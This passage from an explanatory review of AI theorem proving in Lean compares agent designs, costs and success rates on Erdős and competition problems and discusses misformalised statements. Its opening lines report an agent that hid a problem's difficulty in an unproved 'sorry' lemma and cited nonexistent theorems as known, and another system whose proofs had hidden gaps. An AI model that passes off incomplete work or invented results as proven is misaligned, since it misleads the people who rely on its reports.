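When the full agent failed, it had often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma, marked "sorry", that restated the target in other words. It also relied on nonexistent theorems that it presented as known. M2's proofs had similar hidden gaps, which its judge rarely detected. Lean rejects both kinds of gap automatically.

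### One long attempt or several short ones

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran the comparison that is missing for the natural-language systems. They built a simple loop in which a model edits a Lean proof, reads the errors and searches Lean's library until it succeeds or reaches its spending limit. They used the same model as Tsoukalas and colleagues and compared the results on five open Erdős problems.

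One long h1 attempt succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time, at an average cost of $121 per success. The basic agent succeeded 75.4 per cent of the time with three attempts, at $191, and the full agent 76 per cent of the time, at $317. These averages exclude the cost of failed runs. With failed runs included, one long h1 attempt cost $138, while three shorter h1 attempts cost $202 to reach at least the same success rate. At larger budgets, repeated attempts succeeded more often than a single one.

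Continuing from a failed proof was therefore more efficient than starting again, up to a point. The evidence is narrow because the comparison covers only problems that all three systems had solved at least once. On a sixth problem, Problem 125, Lean timed out on all 16 h1 attempts, but the full agent succeeded. The separate attempts also used Lean's feedback, so the experiment compares long revision with short revision, not with single-pass proofs.

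How the model uses the feedback also matters. AxProverBase, an older loop, has the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of errors, while h1 has it make small edits and check each one. With Gemini 3 Flash and $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems and h1 solved 69. The loops differ in other ways, such as their search tools, so Moalla and colleagues cannot attribute the gap to editing alone.

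On competition problems, Lean-based systems are now ahead of the natural-language ones described above. h1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six IMO 2026 problems for about $8 each, and Zhang and colleagues' system also proved all six. Nvidia's 30 points came from a different model run without outside tools, so the difference does not show how much Lean contributed.

### What Lean does not check

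Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended question. Suppose someone translated the AIME problem about number bases and left out the condition that b exceeds 9. With b any positive integer, the true sum would be 78. Lean would accept a proof of 78 and reject every attempt to prove 70, so its feedback would lead the model away from the right answer even though it checked every proof correctly.

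Experienced formalisers make such mistakes. Moalla and colleagues found several faulty statements in a public collection of formal conjectures because h1 refuted them with short proofs. One was the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional spaces, with a hypothesis missing. In the Erdős study, the full agent proved two statements by reading "density" as natural density, the limit, as N grows, of the proportion of whole numbers up to N that belong to a set. After the wording was changed to lower density for one problem and upper density for the other, the agent solved both again.

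Sometimes the intended question is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the first formal proof settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether that was the intended version. A further formal proof in January 2026 settled the matter.

A person or an automated check must therefore compare the formal statement with the original question. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts do this for every Erdős solution. A model had translated another 492 conjectures, about integer sequences, into Lean, and for these they also required the agent to prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's known first terms. The agent proved 44 conjectures that passed a manual review.

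*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the comparison. A model answers a question in ordinary language, a second model translates the question and answer into a Lean statement, and a language-model judge accepts or rejects the translation before any proof begins. If the proof fails, the judge decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code was wrong, since the compiler's error message does not show which. The system then reworks the solution or repairs the code. Leang and colleagues report that this feedback beat independent resampling on difficult problems. They call the result a soft certificate, because if the judge overlooks a missing condition, Lean will certify the answer to a different question.
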